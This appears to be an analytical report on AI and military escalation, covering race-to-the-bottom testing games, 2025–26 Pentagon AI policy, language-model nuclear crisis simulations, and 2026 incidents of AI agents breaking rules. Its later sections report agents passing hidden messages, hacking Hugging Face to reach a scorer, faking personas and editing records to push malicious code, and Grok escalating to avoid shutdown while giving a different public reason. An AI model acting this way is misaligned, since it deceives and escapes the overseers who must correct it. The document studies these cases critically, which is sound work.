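In a simpler game with invented numbers, the decision to skip testing depends heavily on how much harm the states expect from an accident. Two states are developing the same kind of AI weapon, and fielding it first is worth 10. If both test their weapons, or neither does, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one skips the tests, its chance rises to 80 percent. Each state that skips them has an independent 20 percent chance of causing an accident, and any accident harms both states.

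Suppose an accident costs 10. If both states test, each can expect 5. A state that skips tests against a tester can expect

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6,

while the tester gets 0.2 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 0. If both skip, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent, so each gets 5 − 3.6 = 1.4.

Each state does better by skipping safety testing, whatever its rival does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if the rival tests, and 1.4 instead of 0 if the rival also skips. Both states therefore skip and get 1.4, though they would each get 5 if both tested. Promising each other to test would not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

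| Cost of an accident | Both test | Only one skips | Both skip | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 each | Skipper 6, tester 0 | 1.4 each | Both skip |
| 17 | 5 each | Skipper 4.6, tester −1.4 | −1.1 each | Each does best to copy the other |
| 20 | 5 each | Skipper 4, tester −2 | −2.2 each | Both test |

When the harm from an accident is 20, testing is best whatever the rival does. When the harm is between 15 and 18.75, a state should test if it expects its rival to test and skip testing if it expects its rival to skip it. Inspections and other evidence of good faith are most useful in this range, because a state that believes its rival is testing has no reason to skip testing itself.

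The outcome depends on how much harm leaders believe an accident would do. If both think the harm is 10 when it is really 20, both will skip testing and lose 2.2 on average. If only one makes this mistake, that state still skips testing, and its careful rival can expect to lose 2 despite doing all its own tests. Convincing a rival that accidents would be terrible may therefore protect a country more than improving its own tests would.

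Fudenberg and Koh found a similar pattern in a more realistic model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. At low levels of risk the firms always end up racing, at medium levels they may race or hold back, and at high levels racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but even very fast research does not rule out a race. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

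In the newer model, restraint is harder when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, but teams in that model choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut it. Firms that can watch each other over time can also respond to cheating, which makes it less attractive. Real developers make many decisions over several years, so the newer model is probably the better guide on this point.

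However, people may not reason as these games assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people race in pairs. In each round, unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and seemed more likely to when they had fallen behind, though the researchers had planned neither analysis in advance.

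This is some evidence against the idea that a frightening enough accident would stop a race. But the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an accident in the testing game hurts both sides. The players also weren't responsible for a country. The finding about opponents fits the middle row of the table, where each side copies the other.

### Weapons rushed into use

Horowitz and Scharre take their historical examples from the two world wars. Before Germany used poison gas in the First World War, it was interested in the weapon partly because it feared French work on it. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. These cases show that states at war will pursue immature technology, but they are weaker evidence that states skip tests because a rival is about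 to field the same technology.

The best-documented case of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. According to Scharre, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous kind of airflow around the rotors. That airflow later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. Even a slow bureaucracy can rush the stage that matters most for safety. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from the initial idea to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

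These two cases show that armed forces do cut tests, but not that rivalry makes them do it. The cases are still worrying, because if a budget deadline is enough to make armed forces cut tests, the fear of losing a war probably is too.

Scharre suggests that companies' rush to beat competitors may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots. Leaders of AI companies now describe a similar problem. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. Their statements suggest that leaders of competing companies find it hard to slow down alone, though they do not show that any company has shortened its tests.

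### The reply that militaries want working systems

Horowitz's main objection in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* is that "militaries want their systems to work". A weapon with serious safety flaws is a bad weapon, so an army that skips safety testing may gain very little.

This objection is to the testing game's assumption that skipping tests raises a state's chance of winning to 80 percent. If untested weapons often fail, the chance might rise to only 60 percent. Then, even if an accident means a loss of just 10, testing gives a state an expected payoff of 5 rather than 4 if its rival tests, and 2 rather than 1.4 if its rival skips. Both states would therefore test out of self-interest, without a treaty or trust.

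The reply is strongest for faults that show up quickly and hurt the side that fielded the weapon. A drone that often crashes will not stay in service for long. The reply is weaker for rare faults, because a missile-defence system that mistakes glare for an attack once in ten years would appear to work nearly all the time. A state might also care less about faults that mostly hurt other countries.

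Scharre agrees with Horowitz that armed forces have strong reasons to want reliable weapons, but adds that they also tolerate many accidents. Accidents caused nearly 32 percent of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020. Officials who rush a new weapon also do not know how much danger they are accepting, because nobody knows a weapon's accident rate before it has been tested.

Horowitz concedes in a footnote that governments may want to adopt AI faster than their armed forces do. His argument is about what militaries want, so it applies less when the pressure to adopt AI comes from political leaders, as much of it now does in the United States.

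### Pentagon policy in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order to speed up defence purchasing and an AI Action Plan that encouraged rapid adoption. The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, went much further in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. It described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by law. It also called for the newest AI models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release.

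Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treated barriers in testing as operational risks. This is an unusually clear official statement of the reasoning behind a race to the bottom. In his memorandum, Hegseth decides in advance that being slow is more dangerous than having a faulty system.

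Trump's June memorandum ordering the update of Directive 3000.09 called for controllable AI as well as faster adoption. The memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), also gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods and asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

Observers disagree about how much the memo changed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as part of a turn towards caution. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that it brings testing inside the government and writes safety standards into the contract, whereas the Biden administration relied on voluntary testing through a civilian agency. But Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the memo dropped the previous policy's multi-layered reviews before deployment.

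Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, find that the memorandum assigns no office or funding to carry out its safety requirements. They support faster adoption, which makes their criticism of the 30-day target more persuasive. If nobody has had time to work out how a model fails, the people using it will learn not to trust it and will work around it in the field. Horowitz's point that armed forces want systems that work therefore counts against a policy meant to help them. The stakes are already high, since American forces used Anthropic's Claude to help generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign.

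The Pentagon also lacks staff for the work. A congressional watchdog found that the department's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of ten posts in February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but its guidance for them would be voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

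All this is good evidence that fear of falling behind has influenced American policy on testing. It is weaker evidence about what the Pentagon has fielded, because laws on testing still apply and the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. American policy doesn't show whether China is cutting its tests too.

### Testing a finished weapon and making AI safe to build

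Scharre proposes that armed forces test AI systems thoroughly under realistic conditions before fielding them, and show rivals that they do so. This assumes that the danger begins when a weapon enters service and that a good test would reveal it. In Foreign Affairs (2019), he wrote that there was no need to fear a robot uprising, because the real threat would come from people.

Alignment researchers worry about the period before a system is fielded. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the disaster follows from building the AI, so there is no later decision about fielding it that would give anyone another chance to stop. A capable system could cause harm while its developers were still training it or using it in their own research, before any buyer could test it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time and money for alignment research and make it harder for the United States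 and China to work together on the problem. They fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

The second disagreement is about what a test can show. A system that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends. Suppose tests therefore reduce the chance of an accident only from 20 percent to 15 percent, and an accident costs 20. In the original game, both states would test. Now, if its rival tests, a state can expect −0.55 by testing and 1.6 by skipping. If its rival skips, it can expect −4.4 by testing and −2.2 by skipping. Skipping is better in both cases, and testing would be better in both only if an accident cost more than 75.

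When tests are poor, states return to the race that fear of a large accident had prevented, because testing slows them down and makes them little safer. Even if both states test, each expects to lose, so both would do better if neither built the weapon. More testing of the same kind would not fix this. Researchers would need better methods for finding out what a system is trying to do, and developers would have to wait for those methods.

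The June memorandum comes close to addressing this concern. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and it directs agencies to prioritise research on steerability. But it also requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a reasonable precaution against a supplier cutting off the armed forces in wartime. It could also delay a fix if a company discovered after delivery that its model had behaved well only during the tests.

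## What language models do in simulated crises

Some researchers study the advice an AI system would give in a crisis between nuclear powers by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. Testing a weapon before it enters service shows little about such advice. In these games, software gives a model a briefing on its country, its rival and the dispute, and a list of possible actions. The model picks an action and writes its reasons. The software then works out the consequences, updates the briefing and prompts the model again. Such games are much cheaper to repeat than RAND's 2020 wargame with human players. Researchers can also read a reason for every move, though the written reason may not be what produced the move.

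### The 2024 studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented nations. All five escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses shifted when the scenario changed. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both studies, later told Politico that "it's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation" (quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*).

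### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports the best-known experiment. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

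On each turn a model assessed itself and its rival, predicted the rival's next move, and then chose both a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions formed a ladder of 30 options. The models saw only verbal descriptions, while Payne used numbers to keep score. These are some of the rungs:

| Value | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender | Withdraw and pay reparations |
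| 0 | Return to start line | Pull all forces back to where they were before the crisis |
| 100 | Maximum conventional effort | All-out war without nuclear weapons |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | Tactical strike on a military target |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | Target major cities and demand surrender |
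| 950 | Final nuclear warning | Prepare a strategic strike |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Attack the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the higher action generally gained territory, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

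| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Action matched signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| Reached 1000 | Never | Twice, both by accident | Once |

While the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Once it moved into the range from 200 to 500, it went further than it had signalled 70 percent of the time. It often threatened cities but never attacked them. Gemini was erratic and described its unpredictability as a tool. It deliberately chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of one game, the only time any model did so.

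GPT-5.2 changed the most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it was cautious, and its rivals learned that they could safely escalate past it. With one, the median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900. In one contest for mineral deposits, the leader on the last turn would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, so it used a nuclear weapon because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and it won the contest.

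No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made a rival back down. Rivals de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level moves, and after 18 percent of those at 450 or above on the ladder.

Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that had them, which included an expected first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. But *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found something similar in a much simpler game, where each player could only attack or do nothing. When the players knew which round would be the last, every game ended in conflict. Game theory predicts this because nobody can punish an attack in the last round. Each player expects an attack then, which gives them a reason to attack a round earlier, and so on back to the start. GPT-5.2's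 change under a deadline may therefore have been a sensible response to the rules, but that is not reassuring because real crises have deadlines too.

### What the 95 percent figure means

Accounts of the study differ on what its most quoted number, 95 percent, measures. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signalling, but the article quotes Payne as saying that 95 percent of games saw tactical nuclear use. Both figures come from his paper. Both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached 450 or higher in 20 games. The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went above 125.

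Payne labels everything from 450 upwards as tactical use. That range includes the threat against cities at 850 and the final warning at 950, neither of which involves firing a weapon. Three times, a model made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The count also includes moves that random accidents in the game made more severe. The 95 percent figure is therefore reliable for signalling by both sides, but is only an upper limit for nuclear use.

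A share of games also sounds more alarming than a share of moves. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model reached 450 or above in at most 11 percent of its moves. The average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each had an independent 9 percent chance of reaching 450, the chance of at least one such move in a game would be

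1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 95%.

This is only a rough guide, because moves in a real game influence one another. Still, the share of games with a nuclear strike is probably the better measure of danger, because a single strike would be a catastrophe however many restrained moves came before it.

### Rules and briefings that favour escalation

Under Payne's scoring rules, a side that kept choosing the less escalatory action lost territory, and a concession would usually have made it lose territory faster. He concludes that willingness to escalate often mattered more than military strength, but that result follows partly from the scoring rules.

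The briefings also encouraged escalation. Gemini chose all-out war in a game whose briefing stated that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". A model that launches after reading this has arguably done what the briefing recommended. That is worrying for a different reason, because a real briefing can be as wrong as the report on the Chinese ship was.

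Accidents also added to the escalation, since they could raise a move but never lower it. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of being raised by one to three rungs. As the LessWrong critique notes, this happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Before the accidents, GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one of those two games and 725 in the other.

In a result that matters for real crises, no model ever disclosed to its rival that its own move had been an accident, although it had that information and could have shared it. Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this a classic error of judgement, but most nuclear-level moves were deliberate, so a rival that assumed so would usually have been right.

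League and Dawson saw much less escalation in their own games than Payne did in his. Two nuclear-armed states in a bitter border dispute set their own aims and found ways out of the crisis, even after one received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the researchers told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives cause the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot tell which difference explains the lower escalation.

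Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on the models' training data. Nuclear strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. Whoever writes the prompt can change the model's objective, but a bias from training would affect every office that used the model.

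### Tests with more models and different prompts

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. A low rate on single questions is weak reassurance about a long crisis, even though this result looks far more restrained than Payne's. At a rate of 2 percent per move, 47 percent of games with 31 moves would include nuclear use.

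The models' answers also varied when the same question was repeated. The researchers asked every question five times, and on the crisis scenarios a model gave the same answer each time for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent of prompts, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

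Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied the language of the prompt. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game in which launching at a defenceless rival guaranteed victory. In a version where the country was going to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and none of the Japanese runs. When the English prompt also told it to write its analysis in English, it launched in 93 percent of runs, compared with 37 percent when the English prompt told it to write the analysis in Japanese. Several other models launched nearly every time in any language.

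GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, with very different results.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Reached 450 or higher in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |

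The rows do not measure quite the same thing, since a game contains many moves, but the results vary too widely to describe GPT-5.2 as simply cautious or aggressive.

### No stakes and few human comparisons

The models faced no real consequences in any of these experiments. Touchent chose the board-game framing partly because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The games may therefore overstate how much escalation a model would recommend if it took the crisis to be real. But an official who wanted a recommendation could get around the refusal by calling the crisis a game.

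The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Payne's models used nuclear weapons more often than humans in the same scenarios, but no humans played those scenarios. Without human players, nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules of the game. Humans might have escalated too, as they did in the Pentagon war games that alarmed the US Air Force in the mid-2000s. Lamparth's study is still valuable, even though its models are now old, because it included human experts.

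Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide data about language models but very little about the people who would run a real crisis. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, accepts them as stress tests of models but opposes basing plans or policy on them without a safety case that others can audit. That condition seems right, since these games are no better than RAND's as evidence of how likely a real crisis is to escalate.

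### Advice to human strategists

In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that he is concerned about models that advise human strategists, and about combat decisions lower down the escalation ladder, where he expects armed forces to use AI soon. He does not expect anyone to give a chatbot the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

For an adviser, instability may matter as much as aggression. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An officer who asks once has a 20 percent chance of receiving that advice. If five officers each ask once, the chance that at least one of them receives it is

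1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

An officer who asks the model once may present its answer to a meeting as the AI's considered judgement, without knowing that most runs would have given a different answer. An officer who already favours a threat can keep asking until the model recommends one. A human in the loop would catch an unrepresentative answer only if somebody ran the question several times and compared the results.

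### Deceiving a rival and deceiving an operator

Payne's results are evidence against the idea that AI fails in a crisis the way a sensor does. Claude predicted its rivals' moves more accurately than the other models did and still escalated to threatening cities, so better perception would not have restrained it. A model that signals one thing and does another also looks more like a strategic actor than a faulty sensor, whether or not it has goals of its own.

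The evidence of deception is weaker than it first appears. According to one of Payne's appendices, a rival saw each signal only after both sides had moved, though another describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn. If the first is correct, a false signal could affect a model's reputation but could not mislead the rival about that turn's move. Accidents may also explain some of the mismatches between signals and actions. In one of its final attacks, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised the action to 1000. Payne lists the signal as 725 and the action as 1000, and presents the attack as a surprise that exploited GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint.

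The models did not obviously hide their plans from the experimenter. In the private reasoning that Payne collected, Claude wrote that it was escalating beyond what its rival expected. Alignment researchers worry about systems that mislead their own operators. Bluffing a rival is not evidence of that here, because the rules allowed players to bluff.

A home-made test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), comes closer to that worry. Each of five models plays ARGUS, an AI handling a minor naval incident for a government. All five de-escalated every time until Fitoussi added a sentence saying parliament had voted to shut the AI down that night if it de-escalated again. Four models still de-escalated almost every time, but xAI's Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs. It kept doing so when the stated risk of war rose from 10 to 60 percent. Grok mentioned survival in its internal reasoning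 in 93 percent of cases, but publicly justified its choice as avoiding "uncontrolled human-led escalation".

The added sentence makes the purpose of the test fairly obvious, and Grok may have been playing a self-protecting AI from fiction. But the other models received the same sentence and behaved differently, so the prompt alone cannot explain Grok's behavior. In the simulation, Grok risked a war to avoid being switched off and gave the public a different reason from the one in its reasoning.

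Fitoussi could see that difference because Grok wrote down its motive. In another of his tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to launch a strike that would save 1,000 of its own civilians but kill 1,000 of the enemy's. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China in an otherwise identical scenario. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same tendency to decide by nationality. Sonnet gave a coherent moral argument each time and never named the enemy's identity as the reason. An operator checking any single answer would have found nothing wrong, and Fitoussi noticed the pattern only by swapping the countries' names.

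## AI as a flawed instrument or as an agent with goals

Analysts who use the escalation framing mostly treat AI as an instrument, which fails when it malfunctions or when people give it bad instructions. Alignment researchers treat a capable AI system as an agent, which can also fail by achieving something its makers did not want. Which view is right affects which precautions will work. When a language model breaks a rule in a simulated crisis, the design of the simulation may be the cause. In the summer of 2026, AI agents also broke rules outside simulations by getting into other organisations' computer systems, and these incidents give each side some evidence.

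### The instrument view in its authors' words

Horowitz and Scharre wrote in their 2021 paper for CNAS that autonomous systems "will simply follow their programming", even where this conflicts with what a commander intended. They added that such a result need not be a malfunction. A government that sends autonomous systems into a crisis commits itself in advance to whatever the software's rules prescribe. Only people have intentions in this account. Horowitz and Scharre do write that AI systems could be "the perfect strategic agents", free of fear and loss aversion. Their examples are programs that play games or fly dogfights, and they suggest that the same general advantages could carry over to war, but people chose the objectives those programs pursue.

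In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz limits his analysis to "algorithms designed to complete a specific task" and sets aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could take on new problems. He expects psychology and organisational habits to shape nuclear risk more than the technology does. He has good reason to be specific, since people tend to use "AI" only for what computers cannot do yet. The instrument view is clearly correct for a program that classifies missile launches, because the program can only classify them.

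It fits general-purpose models less well. The agents in the largest of the 2026 incidents had narrow assignments, but they built their own tools, started projects nobody had asked for and divided the work among themselves. They may not count as AGI, but they resemble the systems he excluded more than the ones he covered.

### What changes if the system is an agent

Treating a system as having a goal is useful whenever that predicts its behaviour better than its instructions do, so the comparison below does not depend on whether software has real desires.

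| | Flawed instrument | Agent with goals | Remedy that weakens if it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the failure | A fault, missing data or a careless instruction | The objective the system pursues | Better sensors and more data |
| Random or directed | Random, or wrong in a fixed way | Directed at an outcome | Averaging many readings |
| Adapts to countermeasures | No | It may look for a way around them | Patches and familiar tests |
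| Failures on both sides | Linked by shared flaws, or by machines reacting to each other | Also linked if the systems share an aim or cooperate | Checking one side's records against the other's |
| Opponent | A rival state, or nobody | The system itself, for both states | Threats and reassurances to the rival |
| Recovery | Switch it off, repair it, restart it | Possible only while people can still stop and correct it | Learning by trial and error |

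A wrong objective is hard to place in the row on sources. An instrumentalist would call it a careless instruction and blame whoever wrote it. That blame is fair in the case of the fictional chip factory, whose managers told their software to minimise outages and lost their machines. It is less helpful when the objective emerged in training and nobody wrote it. In both cases, better sensors would not change the objective.

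Random errors tend to cancel out. If 100 readings of an enemy ship's position each have an independent error of about 10 kilometres, their average will be off by only about one kilometre. If a system shifts every reading 10 kilometres in the same direction, the average will still be off by 10. A badly calibrated sensor can do this too, but its error doesn't depend on what the operator is trying to decide, so engineers can measure and subtract it. An agent might shift the readings only when doing so would affect the outcome.

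Armed forces expect their opponents to adapt, for example by changing radio frequencies when one is jammed, but they don't expect this from their own equipment. The glare that fooled the fictional Global Eye would not change after engineers retrained the software, so a patch could solve the problem for good. If the system is an agent with goals, a patch closes only the route somebody has found, so limiting what the system can reach is a better precaution.

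The row on linked failures is the most speculative, because nobody has observed such failures between rival states. When American software reports a Chinese attack, Chinese records showing no launch could help establish whether the attack is real, provided the two countries' systems fail independently. But if similar training has given both countries' models the same unintended objective, their records might agree and still be wrong.

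The escalation framing also assumes that somebody on the other side can call off an attack, and that leaders can threaten, reassure or telephone that person. If both governments have lost control of their systems, retaliation would fall on people who had not chosen the attack. A hotline would still let the governments compare what they know, but neither could order the fighting to stop.

Recovery matters because most safety engineering depends on learning from failure. Investigators study a plane crash, for example, and engineers use the findings to make later aircraft safer. An AI agent that could prevent people from correcting it might leave them no chance to try again, which is why acting early is so important in the misalignment argument.

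People can lose control whether AI is a flawed instrument or an agent with goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly than most writers on AI do, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

### The incidents of 2026

In May 2026, during training at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this late that month. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. Their repairs happened to wipe the messages, but after testing resumed, the agents had set up a new message board by 8 July.

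The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

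The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes, and submitting them would have been enough to pass. But they had read the research paper behind the test and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained each code, so they spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had not installed. METR's investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and 97 appeared to want access to the scorer or information about it.

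Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI's own security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. By then agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents across six runs. Each incident involved a different organisation's real systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models had therefore not broken out of the test environment. They ran without the filters that normally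 block misuse, but Anthropic noted that they still had their safety training.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic later named two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have explained away signs that the internet was real. The other was recklessness, in which they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet established to what extent the models knew that the systems were real. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

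The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

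In another case published by OpenAI, a long-running internal model posted its results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although it had been told to use an internal channel. The company paused access to the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps, according to *OpenAI Pauses Advanced AI Model After Repeated Security Evasions*. In September OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported, and OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour. Another case is the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal in June.

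METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents show that the July attack was not an isolated event, but the rate of such behavior is unknown because nobody has counted the runs in which agents behaved well.

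### The case for a flawed instrument

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, treated the OpenAI system as an instrument in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, lowered their safeguards and given them impossible tasks with no good way to stop. Developers want agents to persist, but persistence on these tasks could achieve nothing useful. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

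Human choices also explain why the attack lasted so long. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. When the company later ran its current monitoring on the records, it found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Chin and colleagues argue that control requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. OpenAI failed at sensing, and arguably at deciding after the warnings in May, but intervention worked once people knew what was happening. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its alert. Similarly, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus said in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that the weakness of the oversight deserved as much attention as the power of the systems.

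If people caused the problem, ordinary engineering might fix it. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could cut that tendency more than a hundredfold. That figure describes one test and comes from the company whose safeguards had failed. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, by an engineer who spent decades verifying chips and automated vehicles, also treats the company's July reports as a testing problem. Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal the environment, confirm that each task is solvable, state what is off limits and monitor runs as they happen. None of these measures requires a theory of the system's goals.

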